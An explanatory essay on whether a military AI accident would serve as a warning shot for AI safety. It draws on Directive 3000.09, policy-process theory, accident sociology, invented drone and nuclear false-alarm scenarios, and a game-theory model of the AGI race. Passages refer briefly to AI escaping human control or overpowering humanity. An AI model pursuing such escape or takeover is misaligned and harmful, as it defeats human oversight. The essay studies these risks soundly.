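# Whether a military AI accident would act as a warning shot for AI safety

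## What a warning shot is, and what a military AI accident is

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm or escaping human control. In this field, a warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that greatly raises concern about advanced AI and leads people to act on that concern. The term comes from naval gunnery, where a ship fires across another's bow to show what will follow if the other ship does not stop. An AI warning shot can be accidental. A failure that killed many people might serve as one if governments and the public took it as a sign of worse to come.

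Armed forces are an obvious place for such a failure, because they use AI to find targets, plan strikes and, in some weapons, choose what to fire at, and their mistakes can kill people. A military disaster involving AI could change minds about AI in general, or it could be treated as another weapons accident that the service investigates, fixes and moves on from. The question became practical early in 2026, when a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, though AI's role in that strike is disputed.

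### The term and how strict to make it

Some writers credit the phrase "warning shot" to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and his LessWrong post *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano uses the phrase there only in passing and does not define it. He worried that people might see the danger of depending on automated systems but fail to respond until a clear warning shot came, and that they might never get a medium-sized failure if they were good at stopping small ones.

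Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, did define the term in a later discussion on the same forum. He first described a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. He then specified that "substantial" meant more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive at the time would have to change their minds. Because only the event's effect matters, a persuasive book could count as a warning shot, while a deadly accident could fail to qualify.

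Kokotajlo's standard is very high. One objector replied that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics, and that by this standard there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk. Others counted even a boat-racing program that ran up points instead of finishing the race, because researchers learned from it what a badly specified goal can do. Still others reserved the term for events that caused deaths or millions of dollars in losses. People disagree partly because some want a warning shot to supply new evidence of danger, while others want it to alert those who have ignored the existing evidence.

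Whether a military accident counts as a warning shot depends largely on the definition. If a warning shot must convert half the sceptics, a military accident would almost certainly not be one, since few disasters of any kind do that. Nearly every accident qualifies if it is enough for some specialists to learn something. The definition at the start of this section lies between these two and requires both concern and action. Anyone can check for action in laws, treaties and budgets, whereas changes of mind are hard to count. The concern must also be about advanced AI, and a military accident could easily meet every other condition but not that one.

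### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is a gun or missile battery that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it on, its sensors detect the missiles, and its software chooses which to shoot at and fires, because an attack by many missiles at once leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. The crew can still shut it off.

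A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a homing missile that a pilot launches at a particular aircraft. The distinction depends on both what the weapon can do and how a military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that people routinely confuse the terms and that some weapons able to act autonomously enter service as semi-autonomous only because of policy. After an accident with such a weapon, officials and critics could disagree about whether it was autonomous.

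A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets and plans, while a person makes the decision. The US military used many such systems to plan strikes in its 2026 war with Iran, according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said planners asked the software which targets to attack, what to attack them with, and how to organise the attack. In conventional planning, many specialists do this work and check one another. An AI system may weigh the same factors, Clark said, but a person can hardly reconstruct how it arrived at its plan. The person who approves the plan therefore understands less of the reasoning behind it.

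The two kinds are becoming more alike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

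### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. Its best-known provision requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the 2012 phrase, which it considered ambiguous. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been very significant.

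Most of the directive concerns procedure. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. Trained operators must be able to see what a system is doing and switch its functions on and off. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Ship defences like the one described above are exempt from that review if operators supervise them and they fire at equipment, not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

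The department wrote these rules for weapons. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that recommends targets is not, on its own, a weapon. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would close that gap by requiring the Pentagon to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, which Clark called a "big change". Separately, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The 2023 text was in force at the time of the Minab strike. Under it, planning software could contribute to a deadly mistake without anyone breaching the directive, and the obvious remedy would be to widen the directive's scope.

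### Malfunction, misuse and over-reliance

A military AI accident is unintended harm in military operations to which an AI system materially contributed, either by malfunctioning or through the way people relied on it. The Department of Defense takes an equally broad view of failure and lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, cyberattacks, decoys and unanticipated situations as causes. The cause matters because it shapes the lesson people draw from the accident.

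In a malfunction, a system does something its designers did not intend, such as mistaking an airliner for a missile and firing at it. The natural lesson is to find and repair the fault, which works well when engineers understand the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of the most advanced AI, give the example of the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot do the same, because when a model behaves in ways nobody wanted, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare without establishing what went wrong inside it. If they are right,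 investigators could be unable to find the cause of an accident with a modern AI model, and people would have reason to question other models too. The argument is much weaker for older military software, because engineers can read its rules line by line.

Misuse means using a working system in a way that its designers or its rules exclude. Suppose a commander switched on a missile defence system approved for the open sea beside busy civilian air routes. The lesson would then be about discipline and who should have access, and defenders of the technology could blame the user. Unintended deaths from a reckless deployment count as an accident, but deliberate killing with an AI weapon does not.

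Over-reliance is the hardest of the three to assign. The software performs about as well as its makers promised, but people trust it more than that performance warrants. An officer with fifty proposed targets and an hour to review them may approve a bad one that a slower process would have caught. Investigators could blame the officer, the training or the commanders who set the pace. Civilians may recognise the pattern from their own work, so its lesson has some chance of spreading beyond the armed forces. But over-reliance has little to do with the central fear in AI safety, that a highly capable system will pursue goals its makers did not choose.

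Investigators may lack the records to tell these causes apart. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an inquiry would have to rely heavily on the memories of people with reason to fear blame.

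### Five levels of response

Responses to a military AI accident fall on a scale of five levels, from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. Repair of the system. Engineers correct the software or the database, or the service withdraws the weapon.
2. Change of doctrine or training. Commanders add checks, slow the approval of targets or teach operators when to distrust a recommendation.
3. National law or policy on military AI. Extending Directive 3000.09 to planning software would belong here.
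4. Agreement between rival states, for instance a treaty on autonomous weapons or a shared rule about AI and nuclear forces.
5. Rules on AI development in general, such as compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, or limits on building them, whoever the customer is.

Only a response at level 5, or one at level 4 that covers AI beyond weapons, would make the accident a warning shot for AI safety. A ban on autonomous weapons might save many lives and still leave companies free to build more capable general systems. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 show that a level 4 response can leave AI in general untouched. According to news reports relayed in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028.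 Even if binding, that accord would govern only weapons.

The accident must also have helped cause the response. Legislators often have bills in progress when a disaster happens, and a law they would have passed anyway is weak evidence that the disaster changed anything. Governments do not have to move up the scale one step at a time, since an army can repair a system in the same month that a parliament debates AI as a whole.

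### Alarm, or repair

Those who expect a military AI accident to cause alarm think that being killed by a machine is different from other deaths. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, spoke of "a fundamental ethical concern" with leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, and Banner and Backbone reported that nearly 100 countries had pushed for swift, binding rules on weapons that do so. A disaster would make that unease concrete by giving the public names and photographs of victims. Governments would also need less foresight to act, because they are better at responding to a failure that has happened than at regulating one that experts predict.

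Some military AI comes from companies that also sell to the public, which is another reason to interpret an accident broadly. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. If a model that civilians also use contributed to a massacre, it would be hard to treat the matter as purely military.

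Armed forces might instead fix the fault and keep using the technology. They have long practice in tracing accidents to a particular weapon, database, unit or doctrine, which they can then correct. They also have a military reason to keep using AI. The revised targeting doctrine warns of the moral and legal dilemmas of relying on it exclusively, but also holds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. Even critics of the Pentagon tend to frame their concerns in military terms. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon about its plans for Directive 3000.09 and asked how it would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and from AI targeting recommendations. His letter is only mild evidence of how Congress would react to a disaster, because a letter about a weapons directive would naturally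 focus on military risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument for this side on If Anyone Builds It. They reason that an AI system able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that people survive, so any disaster that could serve as a warning must come from a much weaker system. Companies could then blame bad users, or say that the system was not intelligent enough and that the solution is a better one. The military version of that reply might be that a smarter targeting system would have recognised the school. They also point to COVID-19, after which research that makes viruses more dangerous continued around the world with few restrictions, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

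They allow for one exception to both expectations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an opportunity. Politicians who already wanted limits on advanced AI could use a military accident in the same way, even if the system at fault was simple. Without such politicians in office and proposals ready for them to adopt, the most readily available measures after an accident would concern weapons.

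## How disasters change policy, and what a military accident would need

Political scientists have long tried to explain why some disasters lead to new laws while others, just as deadly, change almost nothing. The best-known explanation is in John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on his interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy.

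### Policy windows

Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of the national mood, election results and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes likely when someone joins the three during a policy window, a short period when officials are paying attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs, and many of them spend years waiting for a problem they can attach their solution to.

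The solution usually has to exist before the disaster. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to shift to another problem before anyone can work out a response from scratch, and that most opportunities to change policy pass unused. The grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in March 1989 shows how a ready proposal can help. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about liability for oil spills, but it passed one in August 1990.

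A military AI accident would act mainly on the problem stream. Proposals for rules on military AI already exist, including the House committee's plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to planning software. Proposals for rules on AI in general exist too, but somebody would have to persuade politicians that a battlefield accident was a reason to adopt them. People could interpret the accident narrowly, as a fault in one weapon, database, unit or doctrine, or broadly, as evidence about the dangers of AI in general. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out that Kingdon's theory is meant for conditions of ambiguity, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The choice of remedy would depend on which interpretation people accepted.

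Kingdon also described how a narrow response can grow into a broad one, an effect he called spillover. A victory in one area sets a precedent that advocates can use in the next. After Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, campaigners used similar arguments for safety rules in other industries. A law on military AI might help advocates of general AI rules in the same way, but it might also let legislators feel they had dealt with AI.

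### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, took up the part of Kingdon's theory about disasters. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly uncommon event that does harm, or suggests that greater harm could follow, with the harm falling mainly on one place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at about the same time. Armed forces can easily prevent this, since they may know about an accident for months before anyone else does and can settle on an explanation in the meantime.

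In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland explained that groups try to expand or contain an issue after an event, and that the result depends on the kind of event and on who belongs to the policy community. For a military accident, that community would include the services, their contractors, the defence committees in Congress, and the arms control and human rights groups that already follow autonomous weapons. Most people who work on AI safety would be newcomers to it. The services and contractors would have the most reason to contain the issue, and they would also hold the flight logs and the software.

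Even an event that leads to a new law may teach little. Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, noted that Birkland separates policy change from policy learning, in which officials actually take in something new. Governments often manage the change without the learning. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, described five common patterns:

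- Governments change policy at once and hardly study the event. Congress passed the Patriot Act this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
- An official report states the obvious or covers the government's tracks. Birkland put the White House report on Hurricane Katrina here.
- Investigators report and policy changes, but the two have little to do with each other.
- A careful investigation produces good recommendations, and then cost, delay or political opposition stops them. Some aviation safety inquiries end like this.
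- A careful investigation leads to well-designed changes. Birkland's example is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA required much closer inspection of heat shields and worked to stop foam from the fuel tank damaging the wings.

Only the Columbia pattern is learning in the full sense, and Birkland thought the first three patterns were unfortunately common. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he calls the reports they produce "fantasy" documents and says they are written to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and are generally not about the real causes.

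Federal disaster policy shows that a lesson can enter the law and still change little. Experts had long argued that governments should spend money on land-use controls and better building codes, because reducing damage before a disaster is cheaper than repairing it afterwards. A 1988 law set up grants for such work. Birkland reported in *Lessons of Disaster* that from then until mid-1996 the grants came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief, and that a community had to suffer a disaster before it could get one. A later programme, Project Impact, paid for local preparation in advance, and its supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from the region's 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration ended it that year, and after the September attacks homeland security crowded out what remained. Birkland concluded that officials' behaviour had not changed,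 because handing out relief quickly brings more political reward than preventing losses nobody will see.

His evidence comes mostly from floods, earthquakes and terrorism in one country, and a military AI accident differs from all of these. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article by Birkland and Schwaeble, notes that not every event works as a focusing event and that few researchers study how such events unfold. The theory gives reasons to doubt that a disaster will produce the right lesson, but no way to estimate how often one will.

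### Whether armed forces learn from accidents

The organisation that has a military accident is usually the first to investigate it. Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s over how well such organisations learn.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that systems with two properties will have serious accidents sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" for that reason. The first property is complex interactions, which means that small faults can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in to stop a failure from spreading. Extra safety devices may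 not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Perrow placed nuclear plants and military early-warning systems in this group.

High-reliability theory is an optimistic account of how organisations prevent accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, all of which did very dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited leaders who made safety a priority, backup equipment and people, constant training, and authority that passed to whoever was closest to the problem. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing. Such organisations also study their small errors and rehearse for large ones.

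Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of dangerous incidents in the records and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, even though no US nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. He also argued that politics inside an organisation affects safety, because safety competes with other aims and members have careers and budgets to protect. Operators who expect punishment do not report mistakes, commanders blame the most junior person involved, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. An organisation can then record a near-miss, an event that could have caused disaster but did not, as proof that its safeguards worked.

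Sagan's reasons for doubt apply strongly to military AI. Carrier crews repeat the same task many times a day and see at once whether it went well. A crew using targeting software in a war may never learn that a strike hit the wrong people, and the enemy changes tactics so often that past experience is a poor guide. Modern AI models also fit Perrow's first property closely because their faults are so hard to trace. Coupling depends more on how an army uses the software. A system that proposes targets for the next day leaves people time to check them, while one that fires on incoming missiles leaves almost none.

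Even where it is right, the optimists' theory is about an organisation learning to run its own equipment safely. A navy that learned everything it could from an accident would end up with better software and better-trained crews, which are responses at levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale. Sagan's account makes even those doubtful. Perrow reached a much broader conclusion, that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because better management could not make them safe. But he was an outside critic, and members of an armed service would have little reason to draw the equivalent conclusion about AI.

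### Eight criteria for an AI warning shot

None of these theories is about AI. In 2026 a group of writers on AI safety proposed eight conditions that an event would have to meet to bring about effective action on superintelligence, meaning AI systems more capable than any human:

1. Likely. The event is plausible on present knowledge.
2. Timely. It happens early enough for governments still to prevent something worse.
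3. Visceral. It makes a strong impression on people.
4. Sudden. It happens, or its effects appear, within a short time, so that society experiences a moment instead of slowly getting used to a new situation.
5. Unexpected. It falls well outside what its audience thought plausible, so that people have to revise their beliefs.
6. Attributed to AI. People believe that AI caused it. Whether AI really did matters less.
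7. Provoking backlash. It turns people against continued AI development, and does not make them want more of it.
8. Response available. Someone well placed has a legitimate policy ready.

The third and fourth conditions resemble Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and the eighth is Kingdon's policy stream. Attribution and backlash add to these ideas, because an event can dominate the news and still lead governments to blame something else or speed up AI. The group wants an immediate halt to developing more capable general AI and wrote partly to persuade others not to wait for a disaster, so it had some reason to stress the obstacles. It also set a demanding standard, close to level 5.

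The group applied the first seven conditions to three military uses of AI and left out the eighth, which depends little on the event itself. One use was command and control, with the Maven Smart System as the example. This software combines sensor data and helps the US military find targets. Development began in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 US personnel now use it. Image recognition reportedly made targeting ten times faster, and language models have since made it another five times faster. The group thought command and control would make a weak warning. Secrecy hides most of it, the change has been gradual, and a backlash seemed unlikely when the military was gaining so much with no obvious drawback. If a rival caught up, Americans would want to get further ahead.

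Armed robots did better on visceral effect, since a video or photograph of a machine confronting a person is hard to ignore, and decades of Hollywood films have prepared audiences for it. But each step so far has passed without a worldwide reaction. Drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, and the outrage stayed regional. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and in April Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. The group expected people to blame the manufacturers, or the police forces that deploy the robots, before they blamed AI developers. There is also a strong argument for using robots in war, since Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent. A public that hears this may want its own army to buy them.

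The remaining case was an advanced AI system writing drone software good enough for one drone to defeat ten running the previous generation of software. Officials could not easily dismiss a jump of that size as ordinary progress. But the group expected most officials to see it as an opportunity, and expected any backlash to come from governments that knew they had fallen behind.

The group doubted there would be a backlash mainly because all three cases are advances in which the technology works. That reason would not apply to an accident, but the other obstacles would remain.

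### Two invented accidents

Suppose first that an army launches two hundred autonomous drones at enemy vehicles. The enemy jams their radio links, and the drones fall back on their own recognition software. The software misidentifies a friendly column as the target, and the drones kill forty soldiers. Survivors' phone footage becomes public within a day.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and software that combines satellite and radar data gives a high-confidence warning of incoming missiles. For several minutes commanders prepare to retaliate, until an officer notices that the radar alone shows nothing. Nobody dies, so this is a near-miss. The government classifies the incident, and a newspaper learns of it eight months later.

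| Criterion | Drone swarm kills its own side's troops | False warning nearly starts a war |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass. Armies already use drones in large numbers, and friendly fire is an old problem. | Uncertain. False alarms happen without AI, but nobody knows how far states will trust AI with warning. |
| Timely | Pass. Near-term technology could cause it. | Uncertain. The news comes late, and the next alarm might end in war. |
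| Visceral | Pass. There are forty dead and there is footage. | Fail for the public, which has nothing to look at. Pass for the leaders involved. |
| Sudden | Pass. | Fail for the public, which learns of it months later. Pass for the leaders. |
| Unexpected | Uncertain. It would shock the public, but specialists have warned of it. | Pass for leaders who trusted the software. |
| Attributed to AI | Uncertain. The software chose the target, but the jamming offers another cause. | Pass. The software raised the alarm and the radar contradicted it. |
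| Provoking backlash | Probably fail. People would be angry about swarms and would demand better recognition software. | Uncertain. Leaders would want AI kept away from nuclear decisions, and perhaps nothing more. |
| Response available | Pass for rules on weapons. Rules on AI in general fit the event badly. | Pass for an agreement between the two rivals on nuclear forces. |

The swarm accident meets more of the criteria outright, but the totals are misleading because strength on one criterion doesn't make up for failing another. An event that everybody sees but nobody connects with AI in general will not lead to rules on AI in general. The swarm accident is strong on the conditions that attract public attention but weak on the two that determine what that attention focuses on. Its most likely results are withdrawal of the drones, new training and perhaps a stricter weapons directive, at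 levels 1 to 3.

The false warning would alarm far fewer people, but they would include heads of government, who would know they had nearly started a nuclear war because of a program's output. Those leaders could reach a level 4 agreement without much public pressure. It would probably cover only nuclear forces, since leaders can remove AI from a warning system without restricting the companies that develop it.

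The kind of software involved could change either result. It would be hard to attribute the accident to advanced AI if the software were a small program that a contractor had written for the task, and much easier if it were a commercial model that civilians also use.

### What favours a broad reading, and what works against it

Film audiences already know the story of military machines that turn on their builders, in which the danger comes from the AI itself rather than from something like a faulty database. A drone swarm that killed its own side's soldiers would fit that story better than a mistaken strike on foreign civilians would. It would also have advocates at home, because bereaved military families can get a hearing from legislators in any party, and a government that wanted to call the deaths a technical matter would have to say so to them. But the resemblance to films can backfire.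 Experts could correctly explain that the drones had misread a picture and had not rebelled, and this could make every wider worry about AI sound like science fiction.

An official inquiry might do more than the footage to encourage a broad reading of the accident. The board that investigated the Columbia disaster held NASA's organisation and culture as responsible as the piece of foam that damaged the wing, and used both Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory to explain why. A similar inquiry into a swarm accident could report that the developers had no way to predict how their software would behave under jamming, and that the same was true of civilian systems built by the same methods. It would need independence, access to the software and a mandate wide enough to examine both questions. Even so, the Columbia board's conclusions were about NASA, and few people took them as a lesson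 about complex technology in general.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. A military service can withhold the logs, the name of the software and sometimes the accident itself. It would struggle to hide forty deaths among its own troops, but it could easily conceal which model chose the target.

Habituation works more slowly. People appear to reset their idea of what is normal every few years, so a large change made of small steps causes little alarm. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found in experiments that people saw climate change as more urgent when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a temperature curve. By the time a drone swarm causes a serious accident, the public may have seen years of drone footage and regard the accident as a normal part of war.

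In a war, people can also blame the enemy. In the invented case the enemy jammed the drones, and the government could truthfully say so. People who might have been angry at the software's developers would be angry at the enemy instead, and a critic who asked about AI during the fighting would risk sounding disloyal.

The remaining obstacle is that an accident could increase demand for better AI. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shocked the United States. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how, less than a year later, Congress passed a law putting billions into education, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Americans had heard about Soviet progress for years, but the satellite made them feel its significance, and they chose to compete. The parallel is imperfect because Sputnik was a rival's success, whereas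 a swarm accident would be a country's own failure. But an army that needs drones to match an enemy's will want drones that recognise its own soldiers. A formal model of technology races also suggests that a disaster need not slow the competitors down.

Most of these obstacles are ordinary in war, while a broad reading depends on things that may not happen, such as an independent inquiry. The narrow reading is therefore more likely unless someone has worked beforehand to make the broad one available.

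### Preparing for ambiguous events

Some people in AI safety argue that if an accident could lead to a good response, a bad one or none at all, preparing to shape the response may be very valuable. They add that few people are doing this. In the early years of the field, a common view was that AI would go from seeming harmless to being out of control with nothing in between, which would have made such preparation pointless. Partial failures now look more likely, because present systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and companies replace them often.

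An ambiguous event is hardest to explain in its first days. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that causes several thousand deaths in intensive care units. Hospitals report the deaths separately, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people don't believe them. Explanations of a swarm accident could change in the same way, from jamming to a careless operator, and the software might be identified as the cause only months later.

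Early coverage of an accident matters because its form can affect whom people hold responsible. In experiments with television news, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw stories about particular cases tended to hold individuals responsible, while those who saw coverage of the wider pattern tended to think more about society and government. Reports of an accident are almost inevitably about a particular case, so someone has to explain the wider pattern quickly.

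Advocates can prepare by drafting measures that fit a likely accident, such as requiring armed forces to keep the records an outside inquiry would need, or requiring developers to report serious failures of a model to all its users, military and civilian. They can get to know the defence committees, where AI safety specialists are now little known. They can also explain in advance why an apparently narrow failure might bear on other systems, since people who first hear the argument after the deaths will suspect opportunism. Governments and experts can state beforehand what kind of event would change their minds. Otherwise, critics can fairly say that the idea of a warning shot is circular, because only people who already accept the danger recognise one, and everyone else sees a bug that engineers can fix.

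The main risk in preparing is that people will see what they expect to see. Researchers who think the danger is extreme have a motive to exaggerate ambiguous evidence, and an audience that has heard several false alarms will discount the next alarm. In the swarm case, a campaigner who announced that AI had turned on its makers would lose the argument and some credibility when the inquiry published its findings about jamming. The inquiry would still support the more modest claim that the army sent the drones out even though it could not predict what their software would do when the radio link failed.

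## A game-theory argument that a disaster would not slow a race

Even if a disaster gets politicians' attention, governments may carry on because they fear a rival more than they fear the technology. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan (2025) examined that fear using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Tan argued that a warning shot would not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, revised the paper in May 2026 under the title *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

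Tan tries to explain why the United States and China were speeding up their spending on AI while experts warned of catastrophe. Finance theory holds that when an investment is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain, it is often better to wait, sometimes even with a competitor close behind. Tan argues that waiting normally protects an investor from a bad investment, but doesn't in this race because a rival's failed AGI would ruin everyone.

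### Why the cost of ruin drops out

Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. Deployment costs the leader an amount I. With probability π the AGI works as intended and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a global disaster, which costs each state D no matter who caused it. If the follower gets none of the prize, each state compares two values:

- Leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
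- Following: −(1 − π)D

The values of leading and following both include the same expected loss from disaster, so subtracting the value of following from the value of leading leaves πV − I, which does not contain D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The states in his model care about ruin, but each expects to face the same risk of it whether it leads or follows, so neither has a reason to hold back, however large D is.

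Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that decides against a first strike normally survives, because fear of retaliation restrains its rival too. Its payoff from waiting is then about zero, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one.

### A simplified example

These numbers are illustrative, not Tan's. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3, the prize is 100, the cost of deployment is 10 and D is 1,000. Deploying is worth 30 − 700 − 10 = −680, and letting the rival deploy is worth −700. Both outcomes are terrible, but deploying is better by 20, so both states race.

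| Case | Value of deploying | Value of letting the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −680 | −700 | 20 |
| D doubles to 2,000 | −1,380 | −1,400 | 20 |
| Each state gives itself a 0.3 chance and its rival 0.1 | −680 | −900 | 220 |
| The same, with D at 2,000 | −1,380 | −1,800 | 420 |
| Both states' estimate of success falls to 0.1 | −900 | −900 | 0 |
| The deployer alone pays a further 40 if the AGI fails | −708 | −700 | −8 |
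| The follower receives a third of the prize | −690 | −690 | 0 |

Doubling D makes both states much worse off but leaves the advantage of deploying at 20. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 33, above which leading is better than following, to about 2,367, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. A larger D raises the upper limit and so widens the region.

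When each state trusts itself more than its rival to be careful, it has a reason to win the race, and that reason grows with the harm a careless rival could do. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. If he is right, a disaster that made people take the danger more seriously could lead the states most worried about it to race faster.

### Tan's claim about warning shots

In a short section of the revised paper, Tan expects a warning shot to have no decisive effect on the race unless it changes the payoffs. States might conclude that D is larger than they had thought, but D cancels out, and where each state trusts itself more than its rival, the race would accelerate. His three examples of possible warning shots are an autonomous trading program that sets off a market crash, a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, and attackers who use a freely available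 model to make a new pathogen. None is military, although he thinks the model also applies to other races, including one over autonomous weapons.

This reasoning has a gap. Tan treats a warning shot as news about D, the size of the harm, but he also writes that his examples would confirm "the non-zero probability of ruin", which is 1 − π in his notation. News about π does not cancel out. In the example, an accident that persuaded both states that the chance of success was 0.1 would remove the advantage of deploying.

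This helps less when the prize is larger. The advantage disappears when π falls to I divided by V. With a prize of 10,000 instead of 100, confidence would have to fall to 0.001, and hardly any accident could lower it that far. Tan thinks the prize is enormous, so an accident would have to be extraordinarily discouraging to overturn his conclusion this way.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to impose a cost on the deployer but not its rival, for instance by requiring the deployer to put down a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. In the example, the race stops if the deployer faces a cost above about 29 when its AGI fails. Tan calculates that the cost would have to be twice D to match the choice of a planner who cared about both states, and he admits that nobody could pay that much. The other way is to share the prize, and in the example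 giving the follower a third is enough.

He accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments adopt such measures. His argument therefore covers the effect of a disaster by itself and leaves the political response open. His remedies also need someone to impose them, but the players in his model are sovereign states, and no regulator has authority over the United States and China.

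### Which change a military accident resembles

In the invented drone-swarm accident, the army that launched the drones bears the deaths, the blame and the lost weapons, while its rival loses nothing. That resembles the case where only the deployer bears the loss, which in the example stops the race at 29, far below the D of 1,000.

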